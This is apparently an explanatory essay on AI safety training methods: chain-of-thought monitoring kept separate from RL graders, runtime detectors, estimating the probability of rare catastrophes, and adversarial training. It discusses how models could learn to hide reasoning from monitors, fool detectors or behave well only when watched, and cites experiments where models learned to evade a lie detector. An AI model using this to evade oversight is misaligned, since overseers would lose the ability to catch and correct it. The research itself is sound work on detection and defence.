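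OpenAI addressed this in guidelines published in September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, according to the company, the automated graders that score a model's work should penalise attempts to exploit the testing environment but should not see the model's chain of thought. A separate live monitor should watch for misaligned actions, alert someone on call, and pause the run automatically if necessary. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

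It makes sense for the grader to penalise what the model does and for the monitor to read its reasoning. If the grader punishes a model for cheating on a programming test but not for writing "I could cheat here", the model's reasoning is more likely to reveal the next attempt to the monitor. However, this gives up a training signal that might have caught some bad intentions earlier.

Companies don't always manage to keep monitoring separate from training. OpenAI found that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the training for several released models. It found no clear sign of damage, since seeing the reasoning had little measurable effect on the grades, and scores on a test of how easily the models could be monitored stayed about the same. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis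 and also reported that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of three models to graders in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes.

The reviewer explained how damage could still have gone unnoticed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in 1,000 of these, and the grader marked it down each time. This would affect only about 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts (the review gives a figure ten times too high), but in a very large training run that might be enough to teach the model not to mention such wishes. The reviewer thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such evidence. He expected the reasoning to remain useful for catching harmful actions even if it had.

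Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough to keep it honest. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's habits. Developers can also encourage concealment without using a grader. If they train several versions and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they may be choosing the one that hides its behaviour best. Choosing among five versions still creates some pressure towards concealment, though much less than adjusting the weights millions of times.

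OpenAI uses both training and monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on security and on restricting what models can access. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models in most internal and external settings.

### Two detectors

The vault's owner could apply the same principle by using one detector in training and another at runtime. The two should work in different ways. For example, the training detector could use an honest reporter's answers about each plan, while the runtime detector checks the predictor's activations for signs of tampering. The owner could also build the runtime detector from different data and avoid using its alarms to adjust M.

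He would eventually have to decide what to do when the second detector caught something. Ignoring a blocked robbery would waste a rare and valuable example. Training M on it would make the detector a little less independent, and doing so after every alarm would turn the detector into another training signal. He could investigate each alarm, correct the cause where possible, and build a new detector before relying on the filter again. This would take a lot of work, but real alarms should be rare.

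Running C takes a lot of compute, which suggests using the better, slower detector in training and a faster one at runtime. But once M has been trained against the better detector, that detector is no longer an independent check, and the weaker one has to catch whatever remains. The owner could reserve another slow detector for irreversible actions. If these made up one action in 1,000, it would have to run a million times instead of a billion. Somebody would still need to recognise these actions, and a deceptive M might divide an irreversible action into steps that each looked easy to reverse.

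## Estimating catastrophes too rare to sample

If C finds nothing wrong in a million of M's actions, the trainers still can't tell whether M's failure rate is one in ten billion or one in 10²⁰. Low probability estimation is the problem of telling such rates apart without taking billions more samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where C can be any rule that a computer can apply to M's output, including one that involves judgement. For example, to turn "M writes buggy code" into a precise event, Wu and Hilton suggest asking GPT-4 whether M's output contains bugs and having C return 1 if the answer is yes.

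The Alignment Research Center (ARC) likes this problem partly because the probability is a definite number, which researchers can measure by brute force in small cases, whereas people can argue about what a predictor knows about a diamond. ARC also suggests letting D describe a red team, a group that searches for inputs on which M misbehaves. Even if the team never finds one, its procedure may have a tiny chance of success. The trainers could estimate that chance and adjust M's weights to lower the estimate, even though no sample had ever triggered C.

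### Estimating from structure

The Alignment Research Center's example of a C with three conditions, all of which must hold, shows how structure can help. Suppose the conditions are that a suggested chemical is poisonous, that it spreads through the air, and that it has no antidote. If each condition holds for one action in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by brute force would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Trainers who knew the structure could estimate each condition separately with about a million samples and multiply the results, using three million in all. (They would really want more, since a million samples have a 37% chance of containing no example of a one-in-a-million event.)

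This estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. They might well be independent in a model that produced dangerous chemicals only by accident, but a model that was trying to design a weapon would aim for all three at once. The trainers therefore need to know whether anything inside M could cause the conditions to occur together.

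ARC's 2024 proposal looks for this by following a probability distribution through the network. C can be a neural network too, so ARC treats M followed by C as one longer network. The simplest version approximates the activations at each layer with a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. A Gaussian needs only an average for each activation and a covariance for each pair, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The method has three steps:

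1. Describe the inputs with a Gaussian.
2. At each layer, calculate the averages and covariances of the new activations, and use the Gaussian that has the same ones.
3. At the last layer, read off the probability that the output is 1.

The method doesn't run any inputs through the network, so it doesn't need to find one that causes a catastrophe. But an approximation that works for averages can fail badly for rare events. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose an activation is Gaussian with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before ReLU. Afterwards, its average is about 0.40 and its standard deviation about 0.58. The true chance that it exceeds 4 is about 3 in 100,000. A Gaussian with the new average and standard deviation gives a chance of about 3 in ten billion, roughly 90,000 times too small.

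### What the layers forget

Even with a better curve, working layer by layer would discard information about where each activation came from. In ARC's example, a complicated function h returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, with no pattern an estimator could find. The network's first layer passes on the input x together with h(x). Its second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two values match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. But the estimator tracks only how often each value is 1, so it treats the two values as independent and estimates that they match with probability 0.5.

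To get this right, the estimator would have to detect that both layers calculate the same thing and use one coin flip for both. ARC concludes that the estimator has to model the computation as a whole. But if its distribution includes combinations of activations that no input could produce, the estimator may predict that a consistency check inside M sometimes fails when it never does. If the distribution excludes all such combinations, it amounts to a distribution over real inputs, so it can assign a catastrophe any probability above zero only if it includes an input that causes one.

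Requiring an estimator to use an actual distribution over inputs would often be too restrictive. Suppose a function has a 50% chance of returning 0 for everything and a 50% chance of returning 1 for exactly one of its N inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it returns 1 is 1/(2N), but no distribution over real inputs can reliably produce that estimate. ARC suggests that an estimator might instead track summaries such as averages and covariances, even if no actual distribution has exactly those values.

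ARC has also considered describing activations as sums of independent features. An algorithm could learn these without samples, but it would tend to choose features that explain M's ordinary behaviour. A feature that measured how lethal an action was might be almost useless for predicting typical actions, so the algorithm could leave it out.

### Rare words from small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a trained language model would output a particular token on random input. The models had one, two or four layers and always output the token with the highest score. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, Spanish text, and text in capital letters of a man or woman screaming. For every kind, they drew each token independently.

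To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. For each combination of model and input kind, they selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an input that triggers C has probability 10⁻⁶ under D, but trainers draw from a distribution that gives it probability 1/10. In 1,000 samples, they see it about 100 times. They count each appearance as 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵ of a failure, for a total of about 10⁻³. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives the correct average of about 10⁻⁶.

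Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) samples tokens more often if they individually push the model towards the target. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. MHIS can therefore find tokens that produce the target only in combination, such as when the last two tokens must be the same.

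The other two methods use the model's internals and don't need to find an input that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures the gap between the target's score and the highest score on each sample, fits a normal distribution to those gaps, and uses it to estimate how often the gap is zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) chooses a direction that pushes the model towards the target, then splits the activations just before the output into the amount in that direction and the remainder. It pairs each sample's amount with every sample's remainder, turning about 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the amount and the remainder are independent and contribute equally to producing the target, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be estimated from about 32,000 real samples.

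Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input. The constant represents plain sampling and is the best single guess for all tokens.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
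|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and both kinds of method beat plain sampling, though GLD only barely. Scores varied a lot around these averages. On the four-layer model, MHIS scored 0.55 on one kind of input and 2.30 on another, where the constant scored 2.49. More samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to its assumption of independence.

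The researchers remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find a failure before it can estimate how likely failure is. Suppose M outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that gives a particular code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for its probability. Importance sampling also adds little to training, since using the failures it finds as training examples is essentially adversarial training. Training a model to lower a QLD-style estimate could prevent failures that trainers can't find.

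### How the scores depend on the scoring

These results overstate how useful every method would be in practice. The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Trainers estimating the probability of a real catastrophe wouldn't have true probabilities to fit the formula to.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and uses it to compare the unadjusted estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

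They also tested a new method that works in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them, and the next stage applies a stricter cut-off. If a tenth of the activations passed each cut-off, nine stages would reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹. This method's estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token. When the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better.

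Trainers want to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one, but the two models' true rates of catastrophe may differ by very little. An estimator that greatly overstated both rates could hide the difference. This counts against preferring the estimator that errs on the high side, which otherwise seems the natural choice for catastrophes.

### The matching sampling principle

By 2025, ARC wanted a clearer standard for judging its estimators and chose to compare them with random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is that, for any kind of network, some method can use a short explanation of the network's structure to estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same amount of time.

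To state this precisely, let M_θ be the whole network, including C, with weights θ. Its input has two parts, a context c and the rest, x. The estimator G receives θ, c, an explanation π that is at most proportional in length to θ, and a tolerance ε. It may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, and its error has to satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

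Here E means an average, and Var is the variance, which measures how much the output varies. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the squared error expected from 1/ε² random samples. If ε is 0.01, G can take as long as 10,000 runs. For an output that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the typical error can be at most √(0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.005.

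The context stops the explanation π from simply containing the answer, because G has to do well on average over randomly chosen contexts and π is too short to list an answer for each.

ARC also requires G to be "mechanistic", a term it hasn't formally defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an Alignment Research Center researcher, describes this roughly as never assuming that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and its explanation gives no reason to expect any output except 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would suggest an average output of 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2¹⁰⁰, because it can change its estimate only for the 100 inputs it checked. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation for this, which the estimator needs to be given.

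This rule makes more sense for a model that might behave well only when watched than it would for an opinion poll. The researcher describes the aim as breaking the model into simple pieces that can't coordinate to deceive. Examining one neuron at a time wouldn't be enough, because deception would depend on how the neurons worked together.

ARC believes the principle because it expects every surprising regularity to have a reason. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple calculation predicts 50%. Sampling about 10,000 inputs would reveal the difference. The reason might be that only ten of the bits affect the output, and the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If π identifies those ten bits, G can try every combination and get the exact percentage.

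But matching sampling would not be enough for rare catastrophes. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻¹² and G can run for as long as it takes to draw a million samples, so ε² is 10⁻⁶. The formula then allows a typical error of about √(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹²) = 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times the true rate. An estimator that always returned 0 would meet this standard. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure for it to use, which may be right but doesn't follow from the principle.

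An explanation is also useful only if somebody can find it, so ARC has a second version, "train and explain", in which an algorithm builds π while observing training. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

### Why nobody expects exact answers

Suppose M causes a catastrophe exactly when its input satisfies a long list of conditions, each of the form "bit 1 is on, or bit 3 is off, or bit 4 is on". Deciding whether any input satisfies the whole list is a problem called 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case. A fast estimator that was accurate for every network could distinguish a catastrophe rate of zero from a tiny one, and so would solve 3-SAT.

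Rough estimates are much easier. A condition on three different bits holds for seven of their eight combinations. An estimator can treat the conditions as independent and multiply together one factor of 7/8 for each condition. In one of ARC's examples, three conditions apply to five bits, and 20 of the 32 possible inputs satisfy them all, so the true probability is 62.5%. The rough estimate is (7/8)³, or about 67%.

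This estimate is a sensible best guess for a randomly chosen list, because it equals the average over all such lists. It could be very inaccurate for a list selected for having many solutions. Likewise, trainers can't treat a trained network as a random one, because training has selected its weights to make it behave in particular ways.

ARC answers that the information about this selection must have been available during training, since training found M. A process that uses no more compute than training did can therefore have that information too. ARC hopes to run a parallel process that starts with the estimate for a random network and revises it as training changes the weights. The result wouldn't have to be exact, only good enough to detect when M deliberately decides to cause a catastrophe. ARC hopes such a decision will always depend on some information the estimate could include.

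### Networks with random weights

ARC has begun by studying networks with random weights, since every network starts that way. In 2025 it found methods that could compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random input satisfies a random list of logical conditions. Its main result is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a function such as ReLU.

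*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) extends the Gaussian method by tracking more than averages and covariances. These are the first two orders of a series of quantities called cumulants. The third and higher orders are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations are from being Gaussian. The extended method estimates each layer's cumulants, up to some order K, from those of the previous layer. In wide networks, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of activations in each layer.

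To reach a squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², so the new method outperforms sampling when the network is wide enough. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and a sufficiently small ε, but the researchers also tested ReLU networks. With 256 activations per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often runs slower than sampling in practice, because ARC hasn't seriously tried to optimise its code.

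To test the method on rare events, the researchers changed the last function to return 1 only when its input exceeded 3. They gave the method about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The method had a relative error of less than 30% at a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every baseline until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

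That is strong evidence that an estimator can estimate the probability of events it is very unlikely to have sampled. Wu and colleagues also used their method to train a small network to imitate a larger one without running either on sampled inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the method may have become less accurate as training made the weights less random.

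ARC has since invited others to improve on its method through a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds (ARC, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants receive the weights of a random MLP and have to predict the average value of its activations within a fixed compute budget. They can analyse the weights, take samples, or do both (AIcrowd, *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*). Their score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget they use, with a minimum multiplier of one tenth (AIcrowd, *Problem Setup*). Taking half as many samples doubles the expected squared error and halves the multiplier, so sampling less doesn't help.

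AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, points out that a capable AI is unlikely to fall for a staged opportunity to misbehave, so tests that only run the AI may not reveal what it would do with a real one. The contest does not yet address that problem, because it asks for averages instead of the probabilities of rare events, and methods for trained networks are still "the ultimate goal", as AIcrowd puts it.

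### From random weights to a trained model

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how ARC hopes to get there:

1. Monitor training and record new structure as it appears in M's weights.
2. Turn this record into advice for an estimator of the kind that matches sampling.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of M's inputs, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train M to make this estimate smaller.

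The estimators for random networks are a start on the second step. But low-order cumulants work for random networks because departures from a Gaussian are small and spread out. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a trained network, a few specific higher-order departures may matter much more. For example, training might make twenty activations jump together on one kind of input. A method that tracked only pairs and triples could miss this, and tracking every group of twenty would take far too much computation, so the advice would have to identify the groups that matter. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, updating the estimate after each training step, remains to be done.

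Nobody knows what this advice should look like. ARC's researcher thinks it may be a kind of compression. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program and a random seed are enough to reproduce it, though the program takes a long time to run. Useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer but quicker to run than the last. He says that many of these ideas are not fully developed and that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. He would consider it a serious warning sign if ARC kept failing to find one it did understand.

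ARC's most advanced work on trained networks concerns an MLP with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. As of 2025, ARC could write the explanation but could not efficiently add up all the terms required for the estimate. Even the finished method might be slower than sampling in practice.

Wu and Hilton did use trained language models, but the models had at most four layers, and each "catastrophe" was a single token. Blocking one token is easy, and they acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs and interaction with the world. If C consisted of several copies of GPT-5 carrying out an investigation, an estimator would have to analyse that investigation as well as M.

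### Would the estimates be accurate?

Matolcsi doubts mechanistic anomaly detection and also objects to the estimates. His former colleague notes that the criticism predates much of ARC's current agenda, but several of the problems remain open.

An estimator that uses only the model can miss correlations that exist in the world. Suppose the vault's AI opens the door whenever the camera goes dark and the alarm falls silent, and each of these happens on one night in 1,000. If nothing in the weights connects them, the estimator will treat them as independent and estimate that the door opens on one night in a million. But a power cut could cause both. If every dark camera and silent alarm came from a power cut, the door would open on one night in 1,000.

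ARC's researcher replies that trainers can learn about the world from ordinary samples. For example, they can count how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. They would fit a distribution to such data and then calculate how M behaves on it. They need to analyse M mechanistically because training has optimised its weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised the world's data in this way.

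This is a good reply for correlations common enough to appear in the data. If the camera and alarm fail together once in a billion nights, that failure probably won't appear in a million nights of records, and the trainers will have to guess the shape of the distribution where they have no data. The guess can matter a lot. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, assuming that activations followed a Gaussian typically led to about five times the loss of assuming a distribution with more extreme values. Even the better assumption led to some severe underestimates. ARC's researcher says ARC now sees a series of well-defined technical questions here but has spent very little time on them.

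Matolcsi also objects that M may produce long outputs, which could lead to the same catastrophe in many different ways. With the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models, there are about 10⁴⁶⁸⁴ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and an enormous number of them could describe the same weapon. Each token also affects those that follow, so an estimator can't add up the risk one token at a time as if the tokens were independent.

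In theory, ARC's principle covers this case, because ARC intends it to apply to any computation, including a program that runs for a million steps. But ARC doesn't have a method even for random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at each step. It expects these to be much harder than MLPs because reusing weights can create complicated structure by chance. A language model that writes an answer one token at a time reuses its weights in a similar way, and its weights aren't random.

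Sampling methods have made more progress with long outputs. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then use importance sampling to correct for the change. This needs far fewer samples than repeating the prompt, but it works only if the altered model produces the harmful answers, so it could miss a catastrophe that nobody knows how to provoke.

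Matolcsi's remaining objection is that the standard ARC sets for the estimates is unclear. ARC wants trainers to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system", so that if M knows it will meet an input on which it would cause a catastrophe, the estimate reflects that. Suppose M plans to rob a bank when the bank changes its security system, which will happen next spring. During training, M might already have a definite belief about the date, it might only have facts from which it could work out the date if it thought for long enough, or it might learn of the change from the news after training ends.

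ARC's argument about the cost of training helps with what M learns in training, since a parallel process could collect the same information. It helps less with conclusions that M reaches later. ARC acknowledges that this part of the problem is closely related to ELK. With a solution to ELK, the trainers could elicit M's predictions about which situations it will encounter and give those situations more weight in D. They would have to keep doing this after deployment, because M would continue to learn about its situation and an estimate based on its earlier answers could soon be out of date.

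## Training against the specification with an adversary choosing inputs

An estimate of how often M triggers C depends on D, so even a perfect estimator won't reveal a failure in fog if D contains no fog. Trainers can therefore have an adversary choose D and look for the conditions in which M is most dangerous. The Alignment Research Center describes a loop in which two kinds of adjustment happen at the same time:

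- The adversary adjusts D to raise E[C(M(x))], the probability that M triggers C on an input drawn from D.
- The trainers adjust M to lower that probability.

ARC thinks this is a fine starting point for an alignment plan but not a complete one. M might learn to fool C, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability of a catastrophe efficiently when catastrophes are rare.

### Searching for a bad input

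With unlimited computing power, the adversary could test M on every possible input. Christiano describes a procedure that simulates M in every possible situation, adds any catastrophe to the training data with a penalty, and starts again. If M learns competently, the procedure eventually stops, because M needs only a limited number of these examples. In practice, there are far too many situations to simulate. A vault with 300 sensors, each either on or off, can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

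A practical version replaces the exhaustive search with a second AI, the adversary, that plays the outside world. The adversary invents the thief, the weather and the guard's movements, and M responds. The adversary earns a point if M causes a catastrophe and loses one if M doesn't. Each catastrophe becomes a training example for M. Once the adversary has failed a fixed number of times in a row, the trainers let M act in the real world.

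The failed attempts show only that this adversary couldn't find a catastrophe. Christiano imagines that the first failure takes two seconds to find and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The adversary would then find 23 failures in the first year and only ten more by the end of a thousand years. The world is much larger than any training procedure, so M would probably meet some of the failures that the adversary missed.

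Users of a deployed model are also adversaries, and some may search harder than the trainers did. The Alignment Research Center points out that people often bypass AI systems' safeguards shortly after release. A failure with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ on ordinary inputs becomes close to certain once someone finds an input that causes it and sends it on purpose.

### Choosing a distribution

In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary's task is easier because it can raise the estimated risk without finding an actual catastrophe. Letting it choose a distribution D over inputs, rather than a single input, matters when it doesn't know which input is catastrophic. With perfect knowledge and a free choice of D, it would put all the probability on one catastrophic input and raise the average E[C(M(x))] to 1, just as if it had chosen that input directly.

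Suppose the vault's AI fails whenever fog density exceeds 6, on a scale where ordinary nights follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then fails on about one night in a billion. If the adversary shifts the average to 3, the failure rate rises to about one night in 740. The adversary can find this shift without knowing that the danger begins at 6, as long as it has an estimator sensitive enough to detect that thicker fog is worse.

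ARC's Gaussian method would do this for all inputs at once. The adversary would choose the averages and covariances that maximise the estimated risk, and the trainers would change M to reduce it. The importance sampling that Wu and Hilton tested can't fully replace such a method, because it has to find a failing input first.

Without some limit on D, the adversary could raise the average fog density to 20, which no vault will ever encounter. Training against such dense fog might make the AI too cautious on ordinary nights. ARC has considered adding noise to the training inputs to widen D. In the extreme case, D would give every possible input the same probability, so it would include every catastrophic one. But nearly all possible inputs are gibberish, and a model that behaved well on gibberish might still fail in a real robbery.

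Another approach lets the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input and gives Christiano's two requirements for it. It must be fairly easy for M to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which M behaves unacceptably, if any exist. "A masked man is at the door" is a fair description, but "The vault's AI is about to give the diamond to a thief" breaks the first requirement, because every AI fails in that situation by definition.

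Drawing a strict line between fair and unfair descriptions is awkward, so the post proposes weighting each description, α, by its chance of coming true:

risk ≈ the largest value, over all α, of P(α occurs in use) × P(M misbehaves, given α).

If a masked man comes to the door on one night in 1,000, and M would let him in on one such night in 10,000, this description contributes a risk of 10⁻⁷. A description that can never come true contributes no risk. The overseer now has to judge well both how likely a description is to come true and how likely M is to misbehave if it does, even when nobody can show M the inputs described.

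Matolcsi thinks the general idea is promising, and that research on it with much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful. He points out that the estimate could help even if it were wrong as a probability, as long as lowering it also made catastrophes rarer. But he expects the adversary's job to be very hard. The adversary has to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample is realistic, and predict that M might misbehave there without being able to identify a single case. The estimator must also be reliable enough that M can't lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors. If the trainers treat the estimate only as something to push down, they can't use a low value at the end of training to judge how safe M is.

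### Redwood's injury classifier

The best-known test of adversarial training for this purpose used people as the adversary. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work at Redwood Research, explained the reason for the test in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). He divided the alignment problem into telling whether an AI's action is good and preventing rare catastrophes, a division he credited to Christiano. To study rare failures separately, Redwood needed a rule that people could check.

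Ziegler and colleagues chose the rule that a language model continuing a story must never describe someone being injured. A second model, the classifier, checked each proposed continuation and rejected it if it seemed likely to describe an injury. The researchers trained only the classifier, so the experiment tested how well adversarial training improves a filter.

Contractors tried to write stories with an injury that the classifier would miss, and the researchers added the successful stories to its training data. They also used software to paraphrase earlier successful stories, and gave contractors a tool that helped them rewrite a passage until the classifier accepted it. The tool-assisted attacks produced about 4,900 labelled examples for a model with 304 million parameters.

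On ordinary stories, the filter reduced the rate of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%, even before adversarial training. The researchers could set a very strict threshold without making the remaining stories noticeably worse. Adversarial training did not improve the rate on ordinary stories, but it roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool and from 13 to 26 with it.

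A failure rate of 0.003% would produce 30,000 failures in a billion stories. The attack times matter more here, since an adversary can still find a failure in 26 minutes. Ziegler conceded soon after the release that attackers were winning for the time being. He hoped that larger models would learn more from each example, and that a more clearly defined task and attacks that produced more data would help.

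Redwood was less optimistic in a later assessment. It had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and acknowledged falling well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, and some of the remaining failures were blatant. Redwood didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training can't work, because poor choices in the training process might explain the result.

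Researchers have since tested whether size helps by attacking Pythia language models, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on simple classification tasks. Larger models tended to resist attack better, but the effect was weak and inconsistent before adversarial training and clearer after it. This gives some support to Ziegler's hope, though a model that is harder to fool is still far from one that never fails.

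### Training against an imperfect detector

Redwood's contractors could recognise an injury when they saw one. If C makes mistakes, however, the loop can also lower E[C(M(x))] by moving M's catastrophes to places where C doesn't notice them. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* states more generally that when one model supplies the feedback for another, exploiting the first model's weaknesses becomes part of the second model's training objective.

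This doesn't always happen. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave studied when training with a lie detector makes a language model honest and when it makes the model better at lying. They built about 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and used the detector to help label the answers for training. A lie that the detector missed could get a better label than the truth.

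Three things affected the outcome:

- how much the model explored new answers during training
- what share of lies the detector caught
- how strongly the training penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour

The main danger was exploration, which happens in training methods like GRPO, where the model keeps generating new answers and the better ones are rewarded. Some models trained with GRPO learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. But GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when the penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour was strong enough. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, kept the deception rate below 25% at realistic detector accuracies.

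A simple calculation shows why catching more lies can change the result so sharply. Suppose a true answer earns 1 point, an undetected lie earns 2, and a detected lie loses 1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t points, so lying scores higher than honesty on average only when t is below one third. This assumes the model can't tell which lies will go undetected. A model that could tell would lie only in those cases, even if the detector caught 99% of lies overall.

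In later experiments with the Llama and Qwen families, undetected deception was less common in larger models, although this depended on what the detector's training data covered. This is encouraging for training ordinary assistants, but less so for an M that invents new plans, because nobody can ensure in advance that the detector's data cover them. The two safer conditions also limit M. If it learns only from fixed examples, or has to stay close to its original behaviour, it may never discover the unusual designs that people built it to find.

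ARC's planned remedy is to train on max{C(M(x)), A(x)}, so that passing C for an unusual reason also counts as a failure. The adversary would maximise the same quantity, so it would search for inputs on which M might fool C as well as inputs on which C would catch M. This could work much better than training against C alone, if somebody finds a way to build A.

Christiano has given a more cautious rule for cases where people look inside a model and find a potential catastrophe. Unless they have great confidence in their tools, he would prefer them to treat the discovery as a near miss and seriously rethink the project. If they instead trained against the problem and continued, after many rounds they might have removed the failures they could understand and left the others.

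### What an honest reporter would change

If the owner built C from an honest reporter, M couldn't escape the penalty merely by learning what people fail to notice.

But training against the reporter creates a new problem if the reporter reads M's own activations. Suppose it finds the diamond's location in a particular group of M's nodes. When a plan loses the diamond, training can reduce the penalty either by making M choose another plan or by changing those nodes so that the reporter misreads them. The nodes might change meaning even without this pressure, because M has learned a better way to represent the room.

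The reporter therefore has to change as M changes, unless someone can show that it stays honest without retraining. A solution that works only for a finished model, or only for a model that has never trained against its own reporter, isn't enough. ARC's worst-case version of ELK is stricter, because it requires the reporter to be honest however training shapes the model. To use such a solution here, trainers would have to make sure that it also covered training on the reporter's answers.

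The owner could avoid some of this by attaching the reporter to a separate predictor and freezing both, so that M's training could no longer alter the nodes the reporter reads. However, M might learn things that the frozen predictor doesn't know, as in Shimi's examples of a planner that knows more than the predictor. C would then miss catastrophes that M predicted. M could also learn to choose plans whose outcomes the predictor predicts wrongly, so the owner would have to update the predictor periodically and train a new reporter for it.

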